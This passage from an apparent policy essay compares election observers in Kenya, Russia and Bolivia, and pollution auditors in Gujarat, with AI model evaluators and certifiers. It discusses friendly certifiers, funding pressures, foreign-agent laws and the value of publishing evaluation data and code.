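In Kenya, both rebuttals raised the election's rating among people who strongly supported the winning side and lowered it among people who opposed that side, so the effects roughly cancelled out in the average. The credibility attack also made Kenyans slightly more willing to protest.

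The friendly monitor was the more useful rebuttal with the officials, because it seemed to restore about as much confidence as the attack did without making them less willing to continue aid. After the simulated meeting, each official explained their decision to an AI chatbot, and those who had heard from the friendly monitor expressed more uncertainty than those who had heard only the critical report.

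The evidence for the friendly monitor's gain is no stronger than the evidence for the attack's. A difference that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the monitor's approval had no effect, compared with 6% for the attack.

### Why the officials are the closer comparison for AI

Most voters have some experience of the election and a side they want to win. Özkaraca and Pratt argue that foreign officials usually have neither, and that they worry about damaging their careers by acting on information that turns out to be wrong. The officials in this experiment were well informed, answering an average of 5.4 out of six questions on world politics correctly, but their expertise apparently did not do enough to keep them from being fooled.

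A ministry deciding whether to keep a foreign AI model is in a similar position. Its staff have not seen the model fail in the way the testers describe, and they have to defend their decision to a minister or an auditor. Switching the model off has immediate and visible drawbacks. If two respectable-looking institutes disagree, the safest career choice for an official may be to commission another review and leave the model running in the meantime. The friendly institute could therefore help keep the model in use without persuading anyone that it was safe.

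The comparison is not exact, because the American officials had only a few minutes and no chance to look up the East African Community's record. A ministry has weeks, and could find out whether a certifier had ever failed anything. It might also have a stake in the outcome if it chose the model, which would make it behave more like the Kenyans who supported the president.

A ministry that did look up the record should often give a favourable verdict almost no weight. Suppose a certifier passes every safe model and 95 of every 100 unsafe ones. A ministry that initially puts the chance that a model is safe at 50% should raise it to only about 51% when the certificate arrives. If officials react more strongly than that, they probably do not know how rarely the certifier fails a model.

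### How to recognise a friendly AI certifier

A friendly AI certifier, one that approves its sponsors' models whatever their faults, would probably look respectable. Low-quality election monitors tend to have official-sounding names and recruit retired politicians, and some rely on another body's reputation. In 2018, Cambodia's government presented visiting members of right-wing European parties as "EU observers", although the EU had refused to send a mission. A friendly certifier might call itself a regional AI safety council, appoint a former minister as chair and employ some competent engineers. When a foreign institute criticised a model, the council would announce that the model met the same standard the institute had used, much as GUAM did with the OSCE's standards.

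Several obvious checks would not expose it. The CIS had many observers in Azerbaijan, so a large staff proves little. Signing a code of conduct is easy. A report's length is an even worse guide for AI than for elections, because a language model can produce a 43-page report in minutes.

Timing is a better clue. A certificate that appears within hours of a model's release, or before the tests could have finished, resembles Guminsky's praise on the morning of the vote. The ministry can also ask how much the certifier tested, on which version and in which languages, since a few hundred English questions may be as limited a sample as seven polling stations in Baku. Near-identical wording across certificates is another warning sign, as is a rule that lets the developer or a member government stop publication, however good the testers are.

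The most useful evidence would be how the certifier judged models that later proved to have serious faults, which is Kelley's test applied to AI. A long run of passes does not by itself show bias, because the models may have been good. An occasional failure offers little reassurance, since a friendly certifier could fail a minor product to look independent. A ministry would learn more from how the certifier treated its sponsors' most valuable models after other testers had found faults in them.

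## Russia: foreign-funded observers treated as political opponents

Russia backs friendly observers abroad and has spent more than two decades working against observers who criticise elections at home and in allied states. One target is ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, which Moscow can keep out of Russia but cannot close. Another was Golos, a Russian monitoring group that began with foreign grants and that Moscow could close.

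### Moscow's case against the OSCE

*Bias in the eye of beholder?* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve, 2022) traces Russia's complaints back to at least 1999, when it objected that the OSCE put human rights ahead of its other work. In 2003 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan drew up a joint paper opposing OSCE intrusion into members' internal affairs, including their elections. The following year the presidents of nine former Soviet republics accused the organisation of "double standards". Protests over a rigged vote had just brought down Georgia's government, and similar protests followed in Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. ODIHR's evidence of fraud helped to mobilise protesters in some of these countries, so rulers had a practical reason to silence it. The campaign, later known as the Astana Appeal, demanded an overhaul of OSCE election observation but mostly failed.

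Part of the complaint is accurate. When Mochtak and colleagues wrote, every director of ODIHR since 1994 had come from a NATO or EU country, and citizens of those countries dominated its core teams. That is a fair reason for suspicion, though it does not show that any particular finding was wrong.

Russia has also restricted international observation missions. ODIHR cancelled its observation of the 2007 parliamentary election after visa delays and limits on the number of observers. In 2021 the authorities cited the pandemic and would admit only about 60 observers. ODIHR thought it needed far more, so it again stayed away. A government that imposes such restrictions can say that it invited observers and they chose not to come.

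Russia's election commission invited 103 countries and 12 international organisations to observe the parliamentary election of September 2026, and 43 of them had accepted by early July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported that commission head Ella Pamfilova said on the first day of voting that ODIHR drafts its negative conclusions before its experts reach the polling stations and then ignores those who find everything in order.

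Pamfilova conflates conclusions about the conditions before a vote with conclusions about the count. ODIHR examines election law, media coverage and candidate registration, and it can properly reach conclusions on all of these before anyone votes, though not on the count. Early conclusions are suspicious only when they concern something that has not happened yet, as when the CIS mission praised Azerbaijan's vote before it took place.

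Five days later the OSCE announced that the United States had not invited it to observe the November 2026 congressional elections, the first federal elections without an invitation since it began observing there in 2002. ODIHR (2026) said this was out of line with the commitment all members made in Copenhagen in 1990 to invite observers from one another. The OSCE had observed 12 American federal elections by then, which was a good answer to the charge that it inspects only the East. Such reciprocity depends on the most powerful members continuing to accept observers, and one member's refusal makes it easier for others to defend their own.

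### Whether the pressure made OSCE reports milder

Mochtak and colleagues tested whether OSCE reports on Russia and its allies were harsher than the elections deserved, as Moscow's view implies, and concluded the opposite.

The researchers collected 303 final reports from 1995 to 2020, totalling more than 8,700 pages. They read them closely and chose ten of the most favourable and ten of the most critical. They then removed names from the texts, so that mentioning Minsk, for example, could not lower a report's score. An algorithm called wordscores took one report from each group, scored words by how strongly they were associated with the favourable one, and used those scores to rate the other reports. The researchers repeated this for all 100 possible pairs so that no single choice of examples decided the result.

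The researchers compared the scores with the Clean Elections Index from V-Dem, a research project that combines country experts' ratings. The two agreed fairly well. The experts' ratings accounted for about 64% of the variation in the reports' scores, and the typical gap between the two roughly halved over the 25 years. The researchers treated the remaining gap as possible bias, so they counted a report as lenient if it was more favourable than the experts' rating would predict. The table shows how much more lenient the reports were towards Russia and the other states behind the Astana Appeal. For comparison, the average report was about 0.06 above or below its predicted score.

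| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra leniency towards Russia and its allies | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | Yes |
| Wealth, trade, population and natural resources | 0.02 | Possibly |
| All of these, plus foreign aid, the mission's size and leadership, and the type of election | 0.03 | Unlikely |

Mochtak and colleagues call this a pushback effect. In their account, years of accusations put the OSCE on the defensive, and it softened its criticism to placate Russia and avoid the reforms Russia wanted.

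The finding is not very secure because it appears only after the adjustments, and some of the factors adjusted for have larger effects than the one at issue. For instance, reports on parliamentary elections are more lenient than reports on presidential ones by about 0.08. The adjusted figure also leaves out any leniency a government may gain by keeping a mission small, since larger missions write more critical reports.

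The explanation is also an inference, because the study contains no direct evidence of why drafters chose milder words. It mostly compares different countries, but following the same countries before and after the campaign began would be a better test. The researchers mention that governments may instead have become better at hiding manipulation, so observers missed it. The experts may have read the OSCE's reports before giving their ratings. One of the researchers, Drnovsky, has worked as an OSCE observer, though the study's argument that the OSCE lacks one bias depends on it having another.

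The negative result is sturdier. Even without any adjustment, the reports were no harsher on Russia and its allies than on other countries.

An AI evaluator could come under the same pressure. If it needs a developer's permission to test the next model, it has a reason to soften its report on the current one. Anyone reading a mild report should find out whether the evaluator was hoping to test the developer's later models.

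### When the charge of bias is fair

Respected observers do apply uneven standards in some places. In *Double standards*, Dodsworth (2018) examined 633 national elections between 1991 and 2012 that Western observers attended. For a poor-quality election, scoring 0.3 on the same V-Dem index (which runs from 0 to 1), Western observers had about a 21% chance of alleging significant fraud if it took place in sub-Saharan Africa and about a 47% chance elsewhere.

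Judith Kelley had already described three pressures that might produce such a gap. Observers may go easy on a government that their sponsors value as an ally or aid recipient, forgive a bad election because the country is making progress, or hold back because an accusation could set off violence. She found evidence for all three. She also found that intergovernmental organisations with more democratic members were less likely to endorse elections, and that non-governmental observers were less likely to endorse them than intergovernmental ones were.

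Dodsworth's results support some of this. From 2002 to 2012, observers were about 13 percentage points less likely to allege fraud where the previous election had ended in riots or protests over it. Credit for progress explains part of the African gap before 2002. The evidence that American military aid bought leniency is weak because it depends on a handful of elections in Egypt, Armenia and Rwanda. Countries that received more foreign aid were, if anything, more likely to face an accusation. None of these factors accounts for the gap after 2002, although many observer groups had by then adopted common standards and better training.

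Habit may partly explain observers' verdicts. An allegation of fraud at the last election raised the chance of another allegation from about 11% to 25% in Africa, and from 26% to nearly 45% elsewhere. Some of this must reflect governments that cheat repeatedly, but Dodsworth suspects that observers also come to expect a certain standard from a country and then accept it.

Observers can lose as much credibility by being too lenient as by being too harsh. In 2017 international observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's presidential election, which the Supreme Court then annulled because the process had not been transparent or verifiable enough. Dodsworth recalls in The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections?* (2018) that Kenyan voters told John Kerry, who had led the Carter Center's mission, not to bother coming back. In 2018 the government of the Democratic Republic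 of the Congo called international observers partial and suggested that they might be unwelcome.

Russia could also cite Dodsworth's work. When she repeated the analysis for other regions, she found that Western observers were more likely to allege fraud at elections in post-communist and former Soviet countries, and in Asia, than at elections of equal quality elsewhere. She suggests that observers may speak more freely where the main regional power is an authoritarian rival of the West.

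This may not contradict Mochtak and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Dodsworth counted headline accusations by every kind of Western observer and compared the region with the rest of the world, including the African countries that observers treated gently. Mochtak and colleagues scored the full text of OSCE reports and compared Russia's allies mainly with other European countries. The same mission could easily issue a blunt press statement and a tactful final report. Moscow's charge therefore has some support when applied to Western observers' headlines, but very little when applied to the OSCE's written reports.

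An AI evaluator can answer the charge more directly than an election observer. It can put the same questions to American, Chinese and local models, hide from its graders which model gave which answer, and publish all the scores. Blind grading would also reduce the effect of habit, because graders who do not know which developer made a model cannot expect that developer to fail again.

### How Russia closed Golos

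Golos began work in 2000, and American and European donors, including the US aid agency USAID, paid for much of its early activity. It documented violations in the 2011 parliamentary election, the 2012 presidential election and the 2020 vote that allowed Vladimir Putin to stay in office until 2036, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

In 2012 Russia expelled USAID and passed a law requiring groups that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that suggests spying. In April 2013 a Moscow court fined the election-monitoring group Golos for failing to register. The evidence of foreign money was a Norwegian human rights prize that Golos said it had returned. Meduza's *Independent Russian election-monitoring group Golos shuts down* (2025) dates the designation to 2013, but the Justice Ministry did not add the group to its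 register until June 2014. Some members founded a new movement under the same name, and the authorities dissolved the original association. The new movement was also designated a foreign agent in 2021.

The case that ended Golos rested on its alleged ties to a European monitoring network, not on its grants. In September 2021 Russia declared the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO) "undesirable", which makes taking part in its work a crime. Police arrested Golos's co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, in August 2023. The Moscow Times reported that prosecutors called Golos "a structural division" of ENEMO, which both Melkonyants and the network denied. The old Golos association had ceased to exist before the ban, the Golos movement had no affiliation with ENEMO, and Russia had never declared either Golos body undesirable.

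On 14 May 2025 the court sentenced Melkonyants to five years in prison, one less than prosecutors had requested, and barred him from public activity for nine years after his release. Each day in pre-trial detention counted as a day and a half, so he was credited with just over two and a half years already served, according to Meduza's *Moscow court sentences Russian election monitor Grigory Melkonyants to five years* (2025). The Moscow City Court later upheld the sentence (Caucasian Knot, *The appellate court upheld the sentence of Grigory Melkonyants*).

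Golos closed on 8 July 2025. In its closing statement, Golos (2025) said that all its participants, and even people who had only asked it for legal advice, could be prosecuted because of the verdict. It advised anyone in Russia to delete old posts that linked to its work. The statement carries a notice in capital letters that a foreign agent produced it.

When Golos closed, Russia lost the organisation that trained observers across the country and turned citizens' reports into formal complaints. Its former leaders expected many of the people it had trained to carry on without it, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Election watchdog 'Golos' announced shutdown* (2025). At the September 2026 election, one project counted 74 cases of people being pressured to vote, and an online map listed about 217 reports of coercion and administrative abuse. The Supreme Court had removed Yabloko from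 the national ballot, where it was the only party that openly opposed the war in Ukraine, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026).

In November a congress of "independent observers" met in Moscow, with a letter of greeting from Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official. Kommersant (2026) reported that the observers had found a record low number of violations. That count is weak evidence that violations fell, because the most experienced observers had already gone. Similarly, a fall in reported faults after a government drives out an AI evaluator would not show whether the models had improved.

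### Laws on foreign money

Russia's approach is severe, but many other governments also restrict foreign funding of civil society groups. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, counted 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries that adopted such restrictions between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt them, especially after competitive elections. The researchers argue that rulers who have just survived a close vote see aid to civil society as help for their opponents. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish the rulers' motives. Some may have had honest worries about foreign influence.

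If a foreign foundation wants to pay an Indian non-profit to test AI models in local languages, the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 requires the non-profit to register with the Home Ministry or get its permission for that grant. Amendments in 2020 routed all such money through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, capped administrative spending at 20% and banned recipients from passing foreign money to other organisations. The non-profit therefore could not share its grant with a university in Assam that had offered to write the Assamese questions. Fees for ordinary commercial services fall outside the Act, so a company selling the same tests to a foreign client would face fewer restrictions than a charity.

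China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, regulates foreign foundations directly. A foundation must either find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it and register an office with the police, or file a temporary project through a Chinese partner. Otherwise it may not fund work in mainland China, and Chinese groups may not accept its money. The law also forbids foreign groups to fund political activities but doesn't define these closely, so funding a report that embarrassed a ministry might count. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so joint research could be more practical than a grant.

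In Russia the local group would risk being labelled a foreign agent. Since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply the label for "foreign influence" without showing that the group received foreign money. The Golos case suggests that working with the wrong foreign network could be more dangerous than taking money from it.

None of these laws stops a foreign evaluator from downloading an openly available model and testing it abroad. They mainly obstruct work that needs people in the country, such as writing questions in local languages or examining how a hospital uses a model. Foreign evaluators may therefore come to favour the tests least relevant to local users, which would give a sceptical government a better reason to ignore their results.

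### Dependence on one donor

Donors can also curtail observers' work by withdrawing funding. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most US foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID as a separate agency. The National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, which had observed elections for decades, received most of their money from the US government. Both laid off staff and ended programmes, and local observer groups that relied on grants through them also lost support.

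The cuts also lent some weight to the sceptics' long-standing objection. If one government can shut an observer down by withdrawing its funding, the observer is not fully independent of that government, even if the government has never interfered with its reports. An AI evaluator that depends on one foundation's grants has the same weakness.

Taking money from several donors who are unlikely to leave together is the best protection against sudden closure. Three Western governments may not be enough, since Britain announced large cuts to its aid budget a month after the American freeze. Donors from rival blocs would be safer, and might also reassure other governments, as the Arab League's divided membership may have reassured Tunisians.

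The OSCE shows how mixed funding can go wrong. Russia and the United States are both members and contributors, but Moscow still called it a Western instrument because Westerners ran its election office. Since the OSCE works by consensus, shared funding also gave Russia a way to hold up the budget. An AI evaluator with mixed funding would need staff from more than one bloc and money committed several years in advance, and no donor should be able to veto a test or a report.

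Disclosure is easier, and a useful statement would list free computing and privileged access to models as well as grants, and say whether any donor saw the findings before publication. Disclosure mainly helps undecided readers. A hostile government can turn the same information into an accusation, as Russia did when it made Golos label its work as coming from a foreign agent.

Local funding removes the most obvious objection, but independent local money is scarce. The most likely sources are ministries that buy AI models and companies that sell them, and payment by the audited party also creates bias. Local funding also doesn't protect evaluators from a government determined to suppress their findings. By the end, Golos's supporters were making monthly donations, and the authorities prosecuted its co-chair over an alleged foreign connection instead. Where that could happen to a local AI tester,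 a foreign evaluator should do the risky work abroad and publish its test questions, so that people inside the country can check the results without joining the evaluator.

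## Bolivia 2019: a fraud finding whose statistics were disputed

Russia objected mainly to who the OSCE's observers were. In Bolivia, the dispute was also about statistics. Observers whom the government had invited accused its officials of manipulating the 2019 election, and part of their evidence was a faulty analysis of the vote count.

The Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body whose largest funder is the United States, observed Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019. Evo Morales was seeking a fourth term, although voters had refused in a 2016 referendum to abolish term limits. To avoid a run-off, he needed either half the vote, or at least 40% and a ten-point lead over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa.

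### From the halted count to Morales's resignation

Bolivia counted the votes twice. For the quick preliminary count, an operator at each polling place sent in photos of the tally sheets by phone. The official count, the only legally binding one, used the paper sheets and took days. At about 7:40 on election night, with roughly 84% of the sheets counted and Morales 7.9 points ahead, the electoral authority stopped publishing preliminary results without a clear explanation. When it published an update almost 24 hours later, about 95% of the sheets had been counted and his lead was 10.15 points.

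The OAS mission responded that evening with a statement expressing "deep concern and surprise" at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend" (reprinted by MercoPress, 2019). The next day the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, called on the OAS to retract the statement. Protests spread, and crowds burned tally sheets in regional electoral offices. The official count gave Morales a lead of just under 10.6 points.

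Bolivia's government then asked the OAS to audit the vote, and Morales agreed to abide by the outcome. On 10 November the auditors released preliminary findings, including poor computer security and an improbable late trend. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada welcomes results of OAS electoral audit mission to Bolivia* (2019) endorsed the audit the same day. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico, calling it a coup. Security forces killed twenty of his supporters within a week. The final audit report, published on 4 December, alleged deliberate efforts to alter the result.

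Crisis Group (2020) concluded that the OAS's statements contributed significantly to the opposition's rejection of the result. They were not the only cause, since many Bolivians already thought Morales had no right to stand, and the halted count looked suspicious in itself.

### The statistical claim

The OAS had hired the political scientist Irfan Nooruddin to analyse the count. He set out his argument in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia’s 2019 election was problematic. Here’s why* (2020). In the last 5% of the count, Morales gained about 167,000 votes and Mesa only 50,000, which lifted Morales's lead from just under 9 points to 10.57. Nooruddin accepted that late sheets might come from Morales's strongholds, but he found the sharpness of the change suspicious, because support for Morales seemed to jump at the 95% mark when it should have kept rising gradually.

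A candidate's lead can grow late in a count without fraud. Suppose 10,000 people vote, 6,000 in towns and 4,000 in villages. The towns split evenly between candidates A and B, while the villages back A by 65% to 35%. Town results arrive sooner.

| | Town votes | Village votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted by 8 p.m. | 5,500 | 2,500 | 4,375 | 3,625 | 9.4 points |
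| Counted later | 500 | 1,500 | 1,225 | 775 | 22.5 points |
| All votes | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 | 12 points |

Candidate A is short of a ten-point lead at 8 p.m. and well past it by the end of the count, even though no voters in the town or village have changed their minds and nobody has tampered with a ballot.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2020), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, found that late-counted votes in 2019 followed nearly the same patterns as in Bolivia's previous election, which nobody had disputed. They explain why in the final version of the paper (2022). Bolivia drafts its poll workers at random from the voters registered at each table, so tables with less-educated voters tend to have less-educated counters, who take slightly longer. Less-educated voters also favoured Morales. Even small delays could change the order, because at the busiest time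 a table that reported ten minutes later dropped from the 36th to the 46th percentile in the queue. Over the evening, Morales's average margin on newly arriving tally sheets rose from near zero to about 40 points. The rise was much flatter once the researchers adjusted for education, region and how rural each area was.

Even a sudden jump in Morales's share of the vote can have an innocent cause. Staff picked sheets to check at random from those waiting. A large pile built up when they stopped overnight, and the next morning they drew from the whole pile, including the late sheets that favoured Morales most. This would produce a jump at the overnight pause, shortly after 8 p.m. on the count's clock. The OAS placed its jump a few minutes earlier, at a point it called arbitrary, and did not say what kind of fraud would begin there.

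### What the re-analyses found

In CEPR's *Analysis of the 2019 Bolivia Election*, John Curiel and Jack Williams tested whether the votes counted before the halt predicted the result. They compared sheets from 1,477 polling places that had reported some results before the halt and some after. Early and late results within each place were very similar. Morales's lead across the group still rose from 7.3 to 20.1 points, because places that favoured Mesa had sent in more of their votes early. In 1,000 simulations based on the early results, Morales finished more than 10.3 points ahead on average.

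Curiel and Williams's conclusion that Morales very likely won outright is less secure than their explanation of the trend. A separate calculation in the same report puts his final lead at about 10.04 points, but it uses the actual late votes from the partly counted polling places. Using their predicted late votes for those places instead lowers the lead to about 9.9 points, just short of the ten needed to avoid a run-off. The early results therefore explain most of the rise from 7.9 points, but they cannot show whether Morales should have finished above or below ten.

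Idrobo and his co-authors examined the supposed jump and found three mistakes. The most important was that the OAS drew its trend line by averaging neighbouring sheets separately on each side of the 95% mark. Suppose Morales's share climbs steadily by one point a sheet, from 50% to 54% before the mark and from 55% to 59% after it. The average is 52% on one side and 57% on the other, so the line jumps five points even though the real step is one. Redrawing the OAS's graph with a standard method that allows for the slope removed the jump.

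The OAS had also left out the 4.4% of sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it said it had included them. In a second graph, based on the official count, it had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick of CEPR found this error. Correcting it removed what the OAS had called a "striking upward trend".

With a more suitable method, Idrobo and colleagues estimated the jump at 2.7 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 7.3. So there was no good evidence of a jump, although a modest one remains possible. They state that they have not shown the election was free of fraud.

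Other researchers still think the numbers show fraud. *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Escobari and Hoover, 2020) estimated that fraud significantly increased Morales's vote. An earlier version relied on the fact that he did better at tables that reported after the halt than at earlier tables in the same polling place. Idrobo's team replied that his share had been rising gradually within polling places all evening, so one would expect some difference. Mebane (2019), using a different model, suggested that fraudulent votes had not decided the result. The dispute continued in 2024, when *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024) answered a newly published article claiming statistical evidence of fraud.

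### What the critics could check

The critics had more data than most people who doubt an observer's report. Bolivia had published photographs of the tally sheets online, along with spreadsheets of results at successive times, so anyone could study the trend. The New York Times obtained further data from the electoral authorities and shared them with Idrobo's team. Kurmanaev reported the team's findings in June 2020 in *A Bitter Election. Accusations of Fraud. And Now Second Thoughts*.

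At first, the critics did not have the data or code behind the OAS's statistics. The annexes listed on the OAS's *Report Bolivia 2019* page cover handwriting, computer systems and printing, but do not include these files. The OAS posted them only after Idrobo's team had circulated a draft, and Rosnick found the sorting error once he could see them. In CEPR's *Observing the Observers*, Jake Johnston and Rosnick also complained that the auditors had not explained how they chose 2,863 tally sheets to check against the originals, or why they then examined only 894.

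Nooruddin's earlier work for the OAS shows why this matters. After the 2017 election in Honduras, he reported that the opposition's lead had collapsed in the same way in every region, and he took this as grounds for doubt. According to Idrobo and colleagues, the regional graphs appear to show the national trend reprinted for each region. Someone with the files could probably have noticed this two years before the Bolivian vote.

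### The servers and the tally sheets

The OAS replied that its case did not depend on the trend. Gerardo de Icaza, its head of election observation, said that "statistics don't prove or disprove fraud" and pointed to falsified tally sheets and hidden computer systems (quoted in Common Dreams, 2020).

The auditors had found an unmonitored server in the preliminary count. That is a serious fault in any election, but it shows only that someone could have changed results. Johnston and Rosnick point out that the security company auditing the system had sent its highest alert about this server just before the count stopped, which may be why the count stopped. The company later concluded that nobody had altered the data. The auditors also compared the tally-sheet images in the two counts and found that the totals matched in 99.8% of cases, though they mentioned this only on page 80 of their report.

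Matching photographs cannot reveal fraud if someone falsified a sheet before photographing it, so the auditors' handwriting analysis is the more serious evidence. It identified 226 sheets, from 86 polling places, that were each partly filled in by someone who had also filled in part of at least one other sheet. At the national average of about 178 votes a sheet, these would hold about 40,000 votes. Morales had cleared the ten-point threshold by only about 35,000 votes, so discarding all 226 sheets could have brought him close to a run-off.

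But discarding the suspect sheets makes sense only if the votes were false. Johnston and Rosnick note that the rules required each official's signature but not their handwriting, and that in rural areas one literate person often helps with the forms. The suspect sheets showed almost the same results as other sheets from the same places, and two-thirds of the suspect sheets had gone online before the halt. The auditors had searched only among 4,692 sheets with overwhelming majorities for Morales's party, so they could not know whether Mesa's strongholds had the same irregularity.

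Morales's former economy minister, Luis Arce, won Bolivia's new election in October 2020 with 55% of the vote. Their party gained votes in almost all of the 86 places, according to CEPR's *Data from Bolivia’s Election Add More Evidence That OAS Fabricated Last Year’s* (2020). This makes it less likely that the party's 2019 vote count was inflated on a large scale there, although its support had also risen nationally. The gains do not establish the title's allegation that the OAS fabricated its claims.

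The OAS has stood by its findings. When Bolivia's attorney general commissioned a study of the election's computer systems, the OAS replied that nobody could ever confirm the 2019 result, according to Caribbean News Global's *OAS General Secretariat reiterates the findings of the Electoral Integrity Analysis*. Given the burned sheets and the weak security, that is easier to defend than a claim of deliberate fraud, but it is also a much smaller claim.

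### American money and Bolivia's return to the OAS

Morales's supporters could easily attribute the audit to the OAS's US funding. The US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, fully endorsed the audit's findings, and critics described the OAS as "U.S.-backed", for example in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Bolivia* (2020). Other governments had taken sides before the audit began. AS/COA, a forum on the Americas, reported that the European Union supported the OAS's call for a run-off, while Mexico, Cuba and Venezuela sided with Morales.

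None of the re-analyses shows that Washington influenced the auditors, and an ordinary mistake would explain the sorting error just as well. American opinion was also divided. Bowman (2019) reports in *Was Bolivia’s Presidential Election Fraudulent After All?* that four members of Congress asked the OAS to answer CEPR's criticisms, and that 98 economists and statisticians called for a retraction. The critics had a sponsor too. Curiel and Williams disclose in their report that CEPR paid them to check its earlier results. A reader who trusted neither funder could still re-sort the times and see whether the trend disappeared.

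Bolivia accepted OAS observers again in 2020 and for local elections in March 2021. In 2025, under President Arce, it hosted them for both rounds of the presidential election. The OAS's *Segundo informe preliminar de la Misión de Observación Electoral de la OEA* (2025) describes a run-off mission of 83 people who visited 1,010 voting tables. The electoral authority announced preliminary results at 7:48 p.m. with 98% of tally sheets processed, and the observers' figures agreed with them. The losing side accepted defeat, although small groups protested in at least four regions. The OAS condemned unfounded allegations of fraud because they damage public confidence.

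Bolivia's leaders may have invited the OAS without having forgiven it. Hyde's work on observation suggests that refusing observers would have looked bad, and European Union observers attended as well. A faster count probably did more to prevent a repeat of 2019 than any change in the OAS's reputation, because it left no long gap in results for people to interpret.

### What earlier publication would have changed

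Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers decide in advance when they will use statistics, have the analysis reviewed, and post data and code with the report. They argue that a disputed election attracts enough researchers for someone to find basic errors quickly. Curiel and Williams published four months after the vote and Idrobo's team nearly eight, so having the OAS's files from the start might have saved them much time.

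Posting the files with the preliminary audit report would have given critics only a few hours to check them, because Morales resigned the same day. To affect events, the OAS would have had to release the analysis several days before its verdict, or publish its findings on servers and tally sheets first and hold back the trend analysis until outsiders had checked it. Earlier release would have done less for the OAS's original statement, made the day after the vote, because that statement contained no analysis to check. A rule against alleging a suspicious trend without publishing the calculation would have helped more.

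Publishing the files would not have replaced the burned tally sheets, shown who had used the unmonitored server or established whether a village clerk was helping neighbours or stealing votes. It might not have kept Morales in office either, since the army and police had their own reasons to act. The dispute with Escobari and Hoover also shows that researchers can have the same election results for years and still disagree about what a count without fraud should look like.

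An AI evaluator could make the same kinds of mistake. A script that sorts model versions alphabetically will put version 10 before version 2, which may show a sudden decline in safety that never happened, and a script that silently drops failed runs can change a score. A ministry's engineer could find either error in an afternoon with the code and the raw scores. An evaluator that must keep its test questions private can still publish the code and scores, and can send them to the developer and the ministry a week or two before announcing that a model is unsafe.

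## Gujarat's pollution audits and the funding of AI evaluators

Critics of the OAS could point to its American funding, but they could not measure how the money had affected its findings. In 2009 and 2010, four economists ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how pollution audits change when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

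Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then roughly $480, while doing the work properly at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Most of the factories were textile plants, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

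### Paying auditors from a common pool

The experiment covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees per factory for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

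At the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at factories under both systems. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. Particulates are the soot and dust in smoke.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measured particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

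Under the old system, 7% of the auditors' particulate readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the re-measurements. This gap rules out the innocent explanation for why the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, which is that factories were aiming for that range to obey the law cheaply.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

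The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower than that of factories under the old system. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams a litre, from an average of roughly 190, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

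The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

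The researchers had too few factories to test random assignment, a higher fixed fee from a central pool and re-measurement separately, so they introduced all three together, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus came later. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

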